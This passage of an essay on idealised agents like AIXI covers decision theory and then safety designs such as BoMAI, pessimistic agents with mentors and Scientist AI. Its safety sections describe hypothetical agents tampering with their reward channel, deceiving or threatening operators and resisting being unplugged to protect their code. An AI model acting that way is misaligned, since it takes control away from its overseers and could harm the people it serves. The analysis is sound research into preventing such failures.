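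Dai's two complaints are therefore in tension. An agent that updates can often recover from a poor prior, because evidence shifts its weights, but an updateless agent keeps choosing by its original weights for its whole life. If the universal prior is faulty, as Dai also believed, giving up updating could make the fault do more harm.

### Could AIXI bind itself in advance?

A defender of updating can say that a sensible agent would foresee the problem and commit itself to paying. Suppose AIXI hears about the game before the toss, and a lawyer offers it a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing to pay. AIXI correctly predicts that without the contract it will refuse on tails and get nothing on heads. If it signs, it will pay on tails because that is cheaper than the penalty. If AIXI has learned that the predictor reads contracts, it also expects $10,000 on heads. The contract is then worth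 $4,950 to AIXI, so it will sign for any fee below that.

All of this fits AIXI's equation, because signing is an action and its effect on the predictor is part of the environment. Merely resolving to pay would not work, because AIXI recalculates the best action in every cycle and its earlier intentions don't appear in the calculation.

AIXI could also build a machine that holds its money and pays whenever such a predictor asks. It might discover that updating would reduce its reward in future games, and pay to have something else play them. So Dai's claim is too strong if it means that AIXI could never discover this. But AIXI would design the machine to pay only where paying could still influence a prediction, and not where the predictor had already tossed the coin and made its prediction. It would protect its future rewards without ever concluding that it ought to pay in Nesov's original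 case, where it learns of the game too late to arrange a contract.

### Actions as causes and actions as evidence

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies how an agent should choose when it is part of its environment. Such an agent's action can affect the world and also be evidence about it. In one example, looking at cat pictures may be a way to put off work and also evidence of bad air in the room. The agents in the paper have a known model of the world instead of the universal prior, so they resemble AIμ more than AIXI, but the same decision rules could be applied to a mixture.

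In their model, a hidden state $s$ may influence both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$ that follows. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the hidden state:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention from outside, so the probabilities of the hidden states stay as they were:

$$P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

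The two rules disagree in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty beforehand. An evidential agent values taking one box at 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. A causal agent keeps the probability of a full box at 0.5 for either choice, so it values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, and it takes both. An evidential agent would take one box even if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time.

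A different example makes evidential theory look worse. A parasite makes its hosts unwell and also makes them like cats. An agent would enjoy stroking a kitten, but people who stroke kittens are more likely to have the parasite. The causal agent strokes the kitten. The evidential agent leaves it alone to avoid evidence of infection, although this does nothing to prevent the infection itself.

Everitt and colleagues extended both rules to agents that act repeatedly. Evidential theory splits into two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also uses everything it would do later. They proved that causal theory has just one natural extension, because an intervention in the future gives no evidence about the present. Their programs made these choices:

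| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Don't stroke | Don't stroke | Stroke |
| Kitten with a doctor | See doctor, don't stroke | Skip doctor, don't stroke | See doctor, stroke |

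The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. The causal agent knows that it would otherwise take both, so it signs if offered the contract before the prediction, but sees no point in signing afterwards. Once it has signed, the penalty exceeds the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes, so the predictor can foresee that it will take one. If the prediction is right, the causal agent finishes with $700,000, while an evidential agent gets the full $1 million without a contract.

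Evidential agents decline to look inside the opaque box before choosing, even when looking is free. After looking, their choice would no longer be evidence about what is in the box, so they would take both boxes. A predictor who foresaw this would leave the opaque box empty. An updateless agent could safely look, because it would take one box whatever it saw.

The doctor can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it wouldn't stroke a kitten if it met one, concludes that it is probably healthy, and saves the fee. The action-evidential agent doesn't count this hypothetical choice as evidence, so it goes to the doctor.

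Neither kind of evidential agent pays in counterfactual mugging, which matches LessWrong Wiki's account of evidential theory in general. The policy-evidential agent refuses because Everitt and colleagues require its policy to remain the best one at every later point. After tails, the best action is to refuse, so the agent can't plan to pay, even though a policy of paying is good evidence about what happens on heads.

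They judge the theories by how much utility each one collects, and conclude that none is the final answer. Causal theory does badly in Newcomb's problem, and evidential theory does badly with the kitten. They also point out that the causal agent's choices depend on whether the modeller puts each uncertainty in the hidden state or treats it as chance. If the modeller moves everything into chance, the probabilities of all histories stay the same, but the causal agent chooses like the action-evidential one. They know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainties go where.

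Ordinary AIXI never treats its own action as evidence about which program is real, so it resembles the causal agent. It may still take one box, because some programs in its mixture fill the opaque box according to its action, and it opens the box only after choosing. If these programs have a total weight of more than 1/1,000 and the others leave the contents fixed, the expected gain from taking one box exceeds the $1,000 AIXI gives up. After many rounds with a good predictor, AIXI would take one box because it falsely believes that its choice causes the contents, although this belief predicts its rewards correctly.

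### Agents that see themselves in others

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter and researchers at Google published in November 2025, builds the evidential approach into an agent much like AIXI. Like joint AIXI, this agent has hypotheses that predict its own actions as well as its percepts. The paper calls them universes. After history $h$ and action $a$, the weight of a universe $\lambda$ is

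$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture of all the universes. The agent uses the new weights to predict what the action will bring. If the prior treats the agent's policy as independent of the rest of the world, actions carry no news about anything else, and the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary Bayesian agent would. It behaves differently only if it thinks that other things in the world may resemble it.

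Such a resemblance matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other player does. But an agent playing against an exact copy of itself will make the same choice as the copy, so it earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

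One example in the paper has two such agents that don't know they are identical. They play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gives a prior probability of $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from the pool defects for $k$ rounds against an opponent who does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

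$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

because the copy hypothesis needs only one policy to have behaved this way, while the other hypothesis needs two. Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy and loses 1 if not, so the agent cooperates once this probability is above 1/2.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the pool has the values of $m_k$ shown here:

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
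|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate forever from the fourth round on. They would instead defect forever if the pool contained so many persistent defectors that $m_k$ never fell below 0.25. The outcome depends on the prior, even though the two agents are identical in both cases.

The paper uses Ockham's principle to argue for a large $\alpha$. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while a universe with two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000. But this compares only individual universes. There are many more ways to combine two different policies than to copy one, and the weights of these combinations add up, so the value of $\alpha$ still depends on the reference machine.

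The general results need strong assumptions. The mixture must give some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. This condition, known as a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy because adding the agent's policy to its hypotheses may change the policy. The paper meets it with reflective oracles or with a new idealised predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can query. The mixture must also give every action a probability above 0, so that the agent can work out what taking that action would be evidence for. The agents must also choose by the action-evidential rule. The paper argues for this rule over the causal one on the grounds that it allows new forms of cooperation and fits the way current AI models predict actions and observations together.

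Under these assumptions, agents in a repeated game eventually come within any chosen margin of what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent predicts almost perfectly what will happen and does what is best according to its own beliefs. Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If the agents all use the same mixture, their play also approaches a stricter equilibrium, in which they agree on what would follow if one of them acted differently.

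These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Mutual defection can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium. When agents see only part of the world and must also learn their rewards, the paper proves that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent may expect disaster from every action it never tries, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

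In another of the paper's examples, an agent that treats its actions only as causes also learns to cooperate if the weight $\alpha$ it gives to an environment that copies its action is above the same threshold. It then falsely believes that its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. The players actually choose simultaneously, but the belief still predicts every percept the agent receives. The simplicity argument for a large $\alpha$ is weaker here, because an environment that copies actions is an extra hypothesis rather than a second use of the agent's own program.

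The self-predicting agents still refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Like AIXI, they update on percepts, so after seeing tails they give no weight to universes in which the coin landed heads. The paper leaves aside theories that evaluate whole policies, partly because these are hard to state precisely for agents that act many times.

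## Limited agents built to be safe

AIXI's decision rule makes it lose money in counterfactual mugging, but engineers who built something like AIXI would have more to fear from its successes, because it maximises the reward signal whether or not the signal measures what they intended. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward rises when a camera detects no dirt. The robot can earn the maximum by cleaning the floor or by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. AIXI would choose whichever action had the higher expected total reward.

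### The reward and what it stands for

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. In each cycle, the agent can send the box a program that rewrites the incoming percept. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but an agent that seeks reward can have it replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

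Suppose the agent gives probability $P$ to worlds that contain such a box, and in those worlds expects an average reward of $\bar r$ per cycle if it leaves the box alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$ per cycle. Leaving it alone gives at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which assumes the maximum reward of 1 in worlds without a box. So the agent will use the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3, but in practice the agent would switch sooner because worlds without a box rarely give the maximum reward.

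Other goals don't help much. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined by its observations would program the box to show it those observations, and that an agent designed to predict well would feed itself an easy sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time, since it learns little from percepts it has written itself. They mostly offer arguments rather than proofs.

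The reward maximiser needs to overwrite only one number, its reward, so it can still see its surroundings. This matters once the environment can change the agent's code. The delusion box gives the agent a reward of 1 in every cycle as long as the agent is there to program it, and Ring and Orseau argue that under reasonable conditions the agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Anyone who might unplug it would threaten that aim. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not learn what its users were trying to teach it.

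*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains why more evidence would not solve this problem. People send a large reward to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent has to work out what it is, and may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, a conclusion that no observation can refute.

Suppose an agent's operators type in its reward at a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, the reward measures how satisfied the operators are. In another, it is whatever number anybody types. If the operators type honestly, the two models predict different rewards only when the agent takes over the keyboard. Ordinary work earns, say, 0.8 per cycle, and 100 cycles are left. If the keyboard model is right, taking over earns 1 in every cycle. If the satisfaction model is right, taking over earns 0 for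 one cycle, and the agent then goes back to work. With probability $p$ on the keyboard model, the expected total reward from trying is $100p+79.2(1-p)$, compared with 80 for staying at work, so the agent tries if $p$ is above about 4%. Real operators might switch the agent off after such an attempt, which gives it a reason to stop them from doing so.

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of this work, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. It would do so because an agent with no other goals can always use more resources to make its reward slightly more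 secure. The conclusion depends on two assumptions, and Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid them.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its percepts, as the natural way to prevent such cheating. The model must be accurate, but that is true whatever the agent's goal, since acting on a mistaken model can be dangerous. It is harder for designers to specify which things in the model matter, the same problem they had with the hospital robot and pain. The next two designs leave the reward signal in place and restrict what an agent will do to get it.

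### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed so that any power it gained would arrive too late to be of use to it. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, called an episode, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step counts as a reward of 0.

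Suppose 8 steps remain in an episode and an honest answer earns 0.7 at each step. BoMAI thinks of a way to persuade the operator to leave at once and build a machine that would give it the maximum reward for a million steps. AIXI, with a long enough horizon, would value this plan at about a million. BoMAI values it at 0, compared with 5.6 for carrying on, because the plan could affect the outside world only after the episode ended. BoMAI would therefore have no reason to take control of its reward, even if it understood how.

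Cohen and colleagues include a human operator because nobody can write a program that rewards a good argument or a promising research agenda. They don't include the operator as a safety measure.

BoMAI also has a mentor, a different person, who sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. BoMAI is more likely to hand over an episode the more it expects to learn from it about the world and the mentor's policy. Since BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over an episode falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the limit BoMAI collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

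That theorem assumes that BoMAI's hypothesis classes contain the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every computable environment and policy. BoMAI is then no better equipped than AIXI to consider the aliens' halting oracle, because its designers have assumed that the room, the mentor and the world outside are computable.

#### What the prior has to do

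Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their incentive argument. The rewards for an episode are final when the door opens, but they are also stored in a memory cell. As in the keyboard problem, BoMAI might model its reward as the number in the cell rather than the number the operator typed. Both models fit every percept so far if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI adopted the memory-cell model, it would have an incentive to trick the operator into starting some process, once outside, that later changed the cell.

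They fill the gap with a designed prior. Each of BoMAI's models is a Turing machine that works in two phases. During an episode, the machine can use only a limited strip of tape and must print the episode's rewards. Between episodes, it has unlimited tape. Each extra square used on the limited strip multiplies the model's prior weight by a fixed factor below 1. If a model's rewards depend only on the room, it can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened outside. If they depend on what the operator will do outside, the model must compute that on the limited strip before printing the rewards, and each extra square this takes lowers its prior weight.

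For example, suppose the frozen-world model uses 1,000 squares, the tampering model uses 1,010, and they are otherwise equally weighted. The odds in favour of the frozen-world model are 1,024 to 1 with a factor of 1/2 per square, and ten billion to 1 with a factor of 1/10. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, so the tampering model then has no influence on its actions.

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. They prove that, as the designers make the penalty more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof relies on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the correct model does, which is plausible but unproved. As evidence,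 they report that among agents with above-median scores on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a public set of test environments, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is weak evidence about the particular models that matter here. Because the correct model needs memory too, a severe penalty also means that BoMAI will need more evidence before that model overtakes smaller, cruder ones.

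BoMAI never has to work out what its reward stands for, because the people who wrote its prior settled that for reasons BoMAI has no way to examine. Their prior keeps BoMAI away from a hypothesis that no evidence has refuted, just as a dogmatic prior can do with AIXI. Cohen and colleagues define "benign" in terms of states of the real world, but they set aside the metaphysical question of what such a state is. BoMAI can run without an answer, though people would need at least a rough one to check whether the assumption about memory is true.

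#### Before the limit

The safety theorem covers only what happens eventually, so an agent that becomes unambitious from episode 10,000 onwards could still do a great deal of harm in episode 9,000. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that the mentor can drill this into it. Dangerous plans require a detailed picture of the outside world, which should take much longer to learn because BoMAI never sees that world. This order seems right, but it is a guess about learning speeds. The follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal claims about the period before the agent becomes unambitious.

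BoMAI might also threaten the operator with a disaster outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues take this seriously because BoMAI would have no incentive to call the disaster off. But they argue that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

Deception is more likely. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and correct ones only so far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think people could experiment with this safely. If an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, then return for another proposal, learning more each time. This should work where mistakes eventually show up, as a failed cancer treatment would. If the team asks which animals are conscious, a mistake may never show up,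 and BoMAI's answers will depend on what the team finds convincing, as AIXI's answers about the continuum hypothesis depend on what the panel finds convincing.

BoMAI's limits rule out any task that takes longer than an episode or requires it to act outside the room. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than any human within the room, because people overlook most of what they could learn from their observations. Given enough data on cancer, it might propose research that its mentor could never have thought of. These expectations are speculative, and the design needs too much computation for anyone to run.

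### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent that works in the open has no door to make its plans useless. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, rely on caution instead. Their agent ranks its models by posterior probability and goes down the list until the total exceeds a number $\beta$, which the designers choose. It judges each policy by the lowest expected reward that any model on this list predicts for it, and follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest:

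$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$$

$\mathcal M^\beta$ is the list, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is again the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$.

Suppose the agent can cross a bridge or take a detour. In one model the bridge is sound, and crossing it gives a reward of 1 per cycle. In another it is rotten, and crossing it gives a reward of 0 for ever. The detour gives 0.6 in both.

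| | Sound (probability 0.9) | Rotten (probability 0.1) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 0 for ever | 0.9 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

AIXI averages over the models and crosses the bridge. A pessimist with $\beta=0.95$ must include both models to exceed 0.95, so it plans for the worst case and takes the detour. A pessimist with $\beta=0.8$ includes only the first model, which has weight 0.9, so it ignores the possibility that the bridge is rotten and crosses. The behaviour changes at $\beta=0.9$. This kind of pessimism differs from a general dislike of risk because a danger counts either fully or not at all, depending on the designers' choice of $\beta$.

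The agent needs the mentor because it learns nothing about the bridge on the detour. Without the mentor, the odds would stay at 9 to 1 and the agent would never cross.

#### When to ask

In each cycle, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their posterior probabilities. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It also draws a random positive margin. If the mentor's result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than this margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

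Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the mentor always crosses or always takes the detour. It draws a crossing mentor and a sound bridge with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. That combination is worth 1, or 0.4 more than the agent's own 0.6. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2, one in five is below 0.4, so the agent asks in 9% of cycles. If the mentor then crosses and receives 1, the agent rules out the rotten-bridge model and crosses by itself from then on. If the mentor takes the detour, the agent concludes that this mentor never crosses and has no reason to ask again.

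Cohen and Hutter prove that in the limit the agent collects at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. The proof assumes that the agent, like BoMAI, starts with some weight on the true environment and on the mentor's actual policy. It also assumes that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive minimum. The agent can consider disasters that would break this condition, but the theorem doesn't apply if one happens.

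The agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it picks heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter also expect a pessimistic agent to outperform people on ordinary tasks. A 99% pessimist should act on any pattern that is 99% certain given its evidence, and they suspect that humans miss such patterns very often. They have no proof of this for complex environments.

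#### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not yet happened and that a program can recognise, within limits on time and memory, from the history and the action the agent is about to take. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never make $E$ happen unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even know that it is possible.

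The proof uses the same trick as a dogmatic prior, but for a useful purpose. For every such event, the hypothesis class contains a twin of the true environment that always gives reward 0 after $E$ happens. The two environments behave identically until then, so the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true environment's. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep the twin on the agent's list, any policy that brings about $E$ has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses another policy or, if all the others also have a worst case of 0, asks the mentor.

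If $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's prior weight, the probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Suppose the twin has a weight of one in a million. For this bound to guarantee 99%, $\beta$ must be 0.99999999. The twin's weight depends on how complicated $E$ is. If each extra bit of program halves a model's weight, the twin has about a millionth of the true environment's weight when $E$ takes 20 bits to recognise, and about a trillionth when it takes 40. Designers who can't describe the catastrophe they fear therefore still have to guess how long its description would be to set $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long introductory period in which the mentor takes all the actions. By the end of it, the true environment and its twins should all have far more weight.

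This design handles one philosophical question well. Suppose that some uploads are conscious and nobody knows which. Some program may correctly recognise the event "the agent hurts a conscious upload", even though no philosopher could identify that program. If nobody has hurt such an upload before, and $\beta$ is high enough, the agent probably won't be the first. Neither the agent nor its designers need a theory of consciousness for this. However, people have often hurt human patients, so the theorem doesn't cover that.

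The same reasoning applies to welcome events. "The agent cures a disease that nobody has cured" is also unprecedented, and a program may detect it as easily as a disaster. With $\beta$ high enough, the agent will leave the cure to its mentor. The agent can't tell in advance whether an unprecedented event will be good or bad, and its guarantee depends on it not trying to make that distinction.

Cohen and Hutter's coin example also shows that the guarantee concerns who takes the last step. Let $E$ be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the agent's choices don't come from a fair coin. They prove that $E$ is certain to happen for every value of $\beta$. The theorem about precedent applies to $E$ too, so for $\beta$ close to 1 the mentor must nearly always pick the final heads that convinces the observer, even though the agent has picked most of the earlier ones. This is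 harmless with coins, but the theorem also allows a case in which the agent's earlier actions have connected a lever to something dangerous, and the mentor, who has often pulled the lever safely, pulls it again. People who rely on the theorem therefore have to trust the mentor in situations that the agent has helped to create.

Pessimism may also stop the agent from taking over the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter argue that if the agent's list includes both the keyboard model and the satisfaction model, the satisfaction model predicts the worst case for taking over, which is bad. In the earlier example, honest work has a worst case of 0.8 and taking over has a lower one. Here too, the agent acts in a way that is acceptable on either reading of the reward without deciding between them, provided that the right reading is on the list. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and write that a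 pessimist ought to take the informal argument for danger more seriously than the informal reassurance.

### A predictor with no goals

Both of these agents still choose actions to get reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting at all. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both parts would attach probabilities to their outputs so that the system doesn't become overconfident in one theory when several fit. The paper sets out a research plan and doesn't prove a theorem about a finished system.

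People could use such a system for scientific work, or to screen the actions of other AI agents by estimating how likely each action is to do harm. Suppose an agent proposes to cross the bridge. The Scientist AI considers both models and reports a 10% chance of ruin. The operators block the crossing if their limit is 5% and allow it if their limit is 20%. The rewards of 1 and 0.6 don't affect the decision. As with $\beta$, somebody has to choose the limit, because no prediction determines what it should be.

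Giving up action removes some of AIXI's worst difficulties. A dogmatic prior, for instance, hardly harms a predictor. But that result applies to forecasts that are later checked against what happened. A guard spends much of its time assessing actions that it will block, so it never sees their outcomes. If everyone takes the detour, nobody finds out whether the bridge was rotten, and the 10% estimate depends on the prior and on what the system has learned from other bridges.

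A predictor can also affect the world through people who believe it. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause it to fail. If engineers trained the system on how its published forecasts turned out, they might teach it to prefer self-fulfilling ones. One precaution is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Even a predictor without goals can become part of an agent that has one. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to bring in the most money, and carry out each answer. The person and the predictor together would then be an agent, with whatever faults come from wanting only money.

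The system leaves philosophical questions to the person asking. "Will this reset hurt the doll?" has no answer until somebody says what counts as hurting. The system could list several theories of pain and give each a probability, but if the theories make the same observable predictions, those probabilities come from the prior, as AIXI's do for two programs that print the same percepts. The system might still be more useful than AIXI, because a person who reads that the answer depends on the theory can stop and think.

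### Competition, approximation and mistaken mentors

A cautious agent earns less every day, while the disaster it guards against may never come. Suppose a thousand companies run agents like AIXI, each agent comes to its own bridge, and one bridge in ten is rotten. Nine hundred companies earn 1 per cycle and a hundred are ruined. A company with a pessimistic agent earns 0.6, so customers and investors will give most of their money to the nine hundred rivals doing better. If everyone instead crosses a single bridge together, the cautious companies will look foolish nine times out of ten, but if the bridge is rotten, there may be nobody left to invest in them.

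Limited agents may still be enough for much work. Genewein and colleagues expect that what today's best AI systems can do will become cheap and widely available, even if the best systems stop improving. They make an exception for adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where each side has to keep up with the other. An agent that waits for a mentor before trying anything new would be at a disadvantage there, and an agent confined to a sealed room could not react to attackers outside it. These designs would therefore need some protection from competition, and the University of Oxford quotes Cohen asking whether policymakers could write laws to prevent anyone from deploying the dangerous kind of agent.

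Nobody can run BoMAI or the pessimist as defined. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep the safety properties in practice, and perhaps in theory, but the bridge example shows why that is uncertain. Programmers who want to save computing time naturally drop the least probable models, but the pessimist's safety comes from improbable models. An approximation that kept only the best model would predict correctly nine times out of ten, and it would walk onto the bridge. BoMAI plans with just one model, but its theorem requires that model to be the most probable of all. A search that missed the simplest benign model might settle on a model that includes tampering, and BoMAI's predictions would look equally good until the first chance to tamper. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has interfered with the computer itself.

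In a Scientist AI, an approximation would have to keep several theories even when one is enough to fit the data. An approximation that kept only the most likely theory would report that the bridge was safe.

The mentor's mistakes are harder to guard against than the programmers'. If the mentor believes that a rotten bridge is sound, the agent falls with the mentor the first time it asks for help. If the mentor avoids a sound bridge out of superstition, the agent in the example never crosses it either. Cohen and Hutter's theorem guarantees at least the mentor's reward, which is only as good as the mentor. Errors about what matters are worse than errors about bridges, because they need not lower the reward. A mentor with more philosophical ability would make fewer of them. But if mentors routinely do something wrong that nobody has yet recognised as wrong, the action has a precedent, and the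 theorem does not rule out the agent continuing it.

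## Philosophical ability without great power

A cautious agent's mentor could have great philosophical ability without being powerful. Human philosophers have no unusual skill at collecting reward. If engineers could build a machine that was better at philosophy than these people but otherwise unremarkable, it could advise powerful agents that are weak at philosophy. But nobody knows how to write such a program, and a machine that reasons well about what it ought to do may not stay harmless.

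### Three ways to handle open questions

In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai asked what the builders of an extremely powerful AI could do about philosophical questions that nobody has answered. He imagined an AI deciding how to use the resources of the whole universe, where a wrong answer might waste most of their potential. The AI would need to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, and that depends on moral philosophy and on what consciousness is. It would also need answers about knowledge, mathematics and decision-making.

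The builders could answer all these questions first and program the answers in, an approach Dai calls Normative AI. For the hospital robot, they would have to write a definition of pain. But they would need to foresee every philosophical question the AI will ever meet. A definition that works for patients and dolls may not cover a patient whose mind runs on two machines at once.

They could instead program the AI to consult the minds of human philosophers, without understanding how those minds do philosophy. Dai calls this the black-box approach. In the white-box approach, the builders would work out what doing philosophy consists of and write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, because too few people had tried it to provide strong evidence that it was too hard. But he didn't see how to begin, and he preferred to make people more intelligent first, for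 example through embryo selection. Researchers could attempt that without having to get everything right the first time.

Dai worried that an AI using the black-box approach would have to become powerful before it could learn what to avoid. For example, an AI's goal might be to do whatever ten particular philosophers would recommend after a thousand years of discussion. To find out in a reasonable time, it has to run accurate simulations of their brains, which takes far more computing power than it starts with. So it must first become superhumanly good at acquiring resources, and it learns what it should have avoided along the way only after it has them. Dai saw no safe way to test such an AI, and no reason to expect it to avoid causing a disaster in the meantime.

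A reader replied that an AI can protect the definition of its goal before it has worked out what the definition implies. But the reader also expected the AI to use the Earth for something else before it understood its goal. As a precaution, the goal could refer to the state of the Earth at a recent date, which would give the AI a reason to record that state before changing it. The reply supports Dai's worry more than it answers it, because the philosophers' first recommendation might be to leave the Earth alone.

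The reader also suggested waiting until people could simulate brains, so that the AI would only have to run a program they had already tested. Dai answered that cruder AI modelled on the brain would probably arrive before accurate simulations.

Another reader would have been happy with an AI that improved life on Earth and left the rest of the universe for later. Someone asked how this AI would stop people from running private simulated hells. The answer was that people would cause such harms, so the AI would need power over people but not over the universe. This smaller task avoids some of Dai's questions, but it still gives a great deal of power to an agent that may not know what pain is.

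### A method that never announces its answer

The white-box approach needs an account of what philosophers do. Dai tried out several in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people do it.

Dai suggested that philosophy may be a completely general but painfully slow way of solving problems. This would explain why people use it mainly to find faster methods. For example, they used philosophy to work out how science should proceed, and now they use science to answer questions about nature. Questions that still have no faster method stay with philosophers, who may work on them for centuries without a final answer.

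He also compared philosophy to a kind of computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine prints its answer and stops, but this more general kind can change what it has printed, and it solves a problem if its output eventually settles on the right answer. Someone who reads "no" on the tape can't tell whether it will change later. The limit-computable forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor behave the same way, but mathematicians have proved that those settle on the right value, whereas nobody has proved this about philosophy.

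If Dai is right, a philosopher with little computing power could be harmless but still no help when a decision is due. Suppose a hospital must decide this year whether it may switch off an upload. Its adviser concluded last year that the upload was probably not conscious, but now concludes that it probably is. The hospital can't know how many more times the answer will change, so it also needs a rule for making decisions before the philosophical question is settled.

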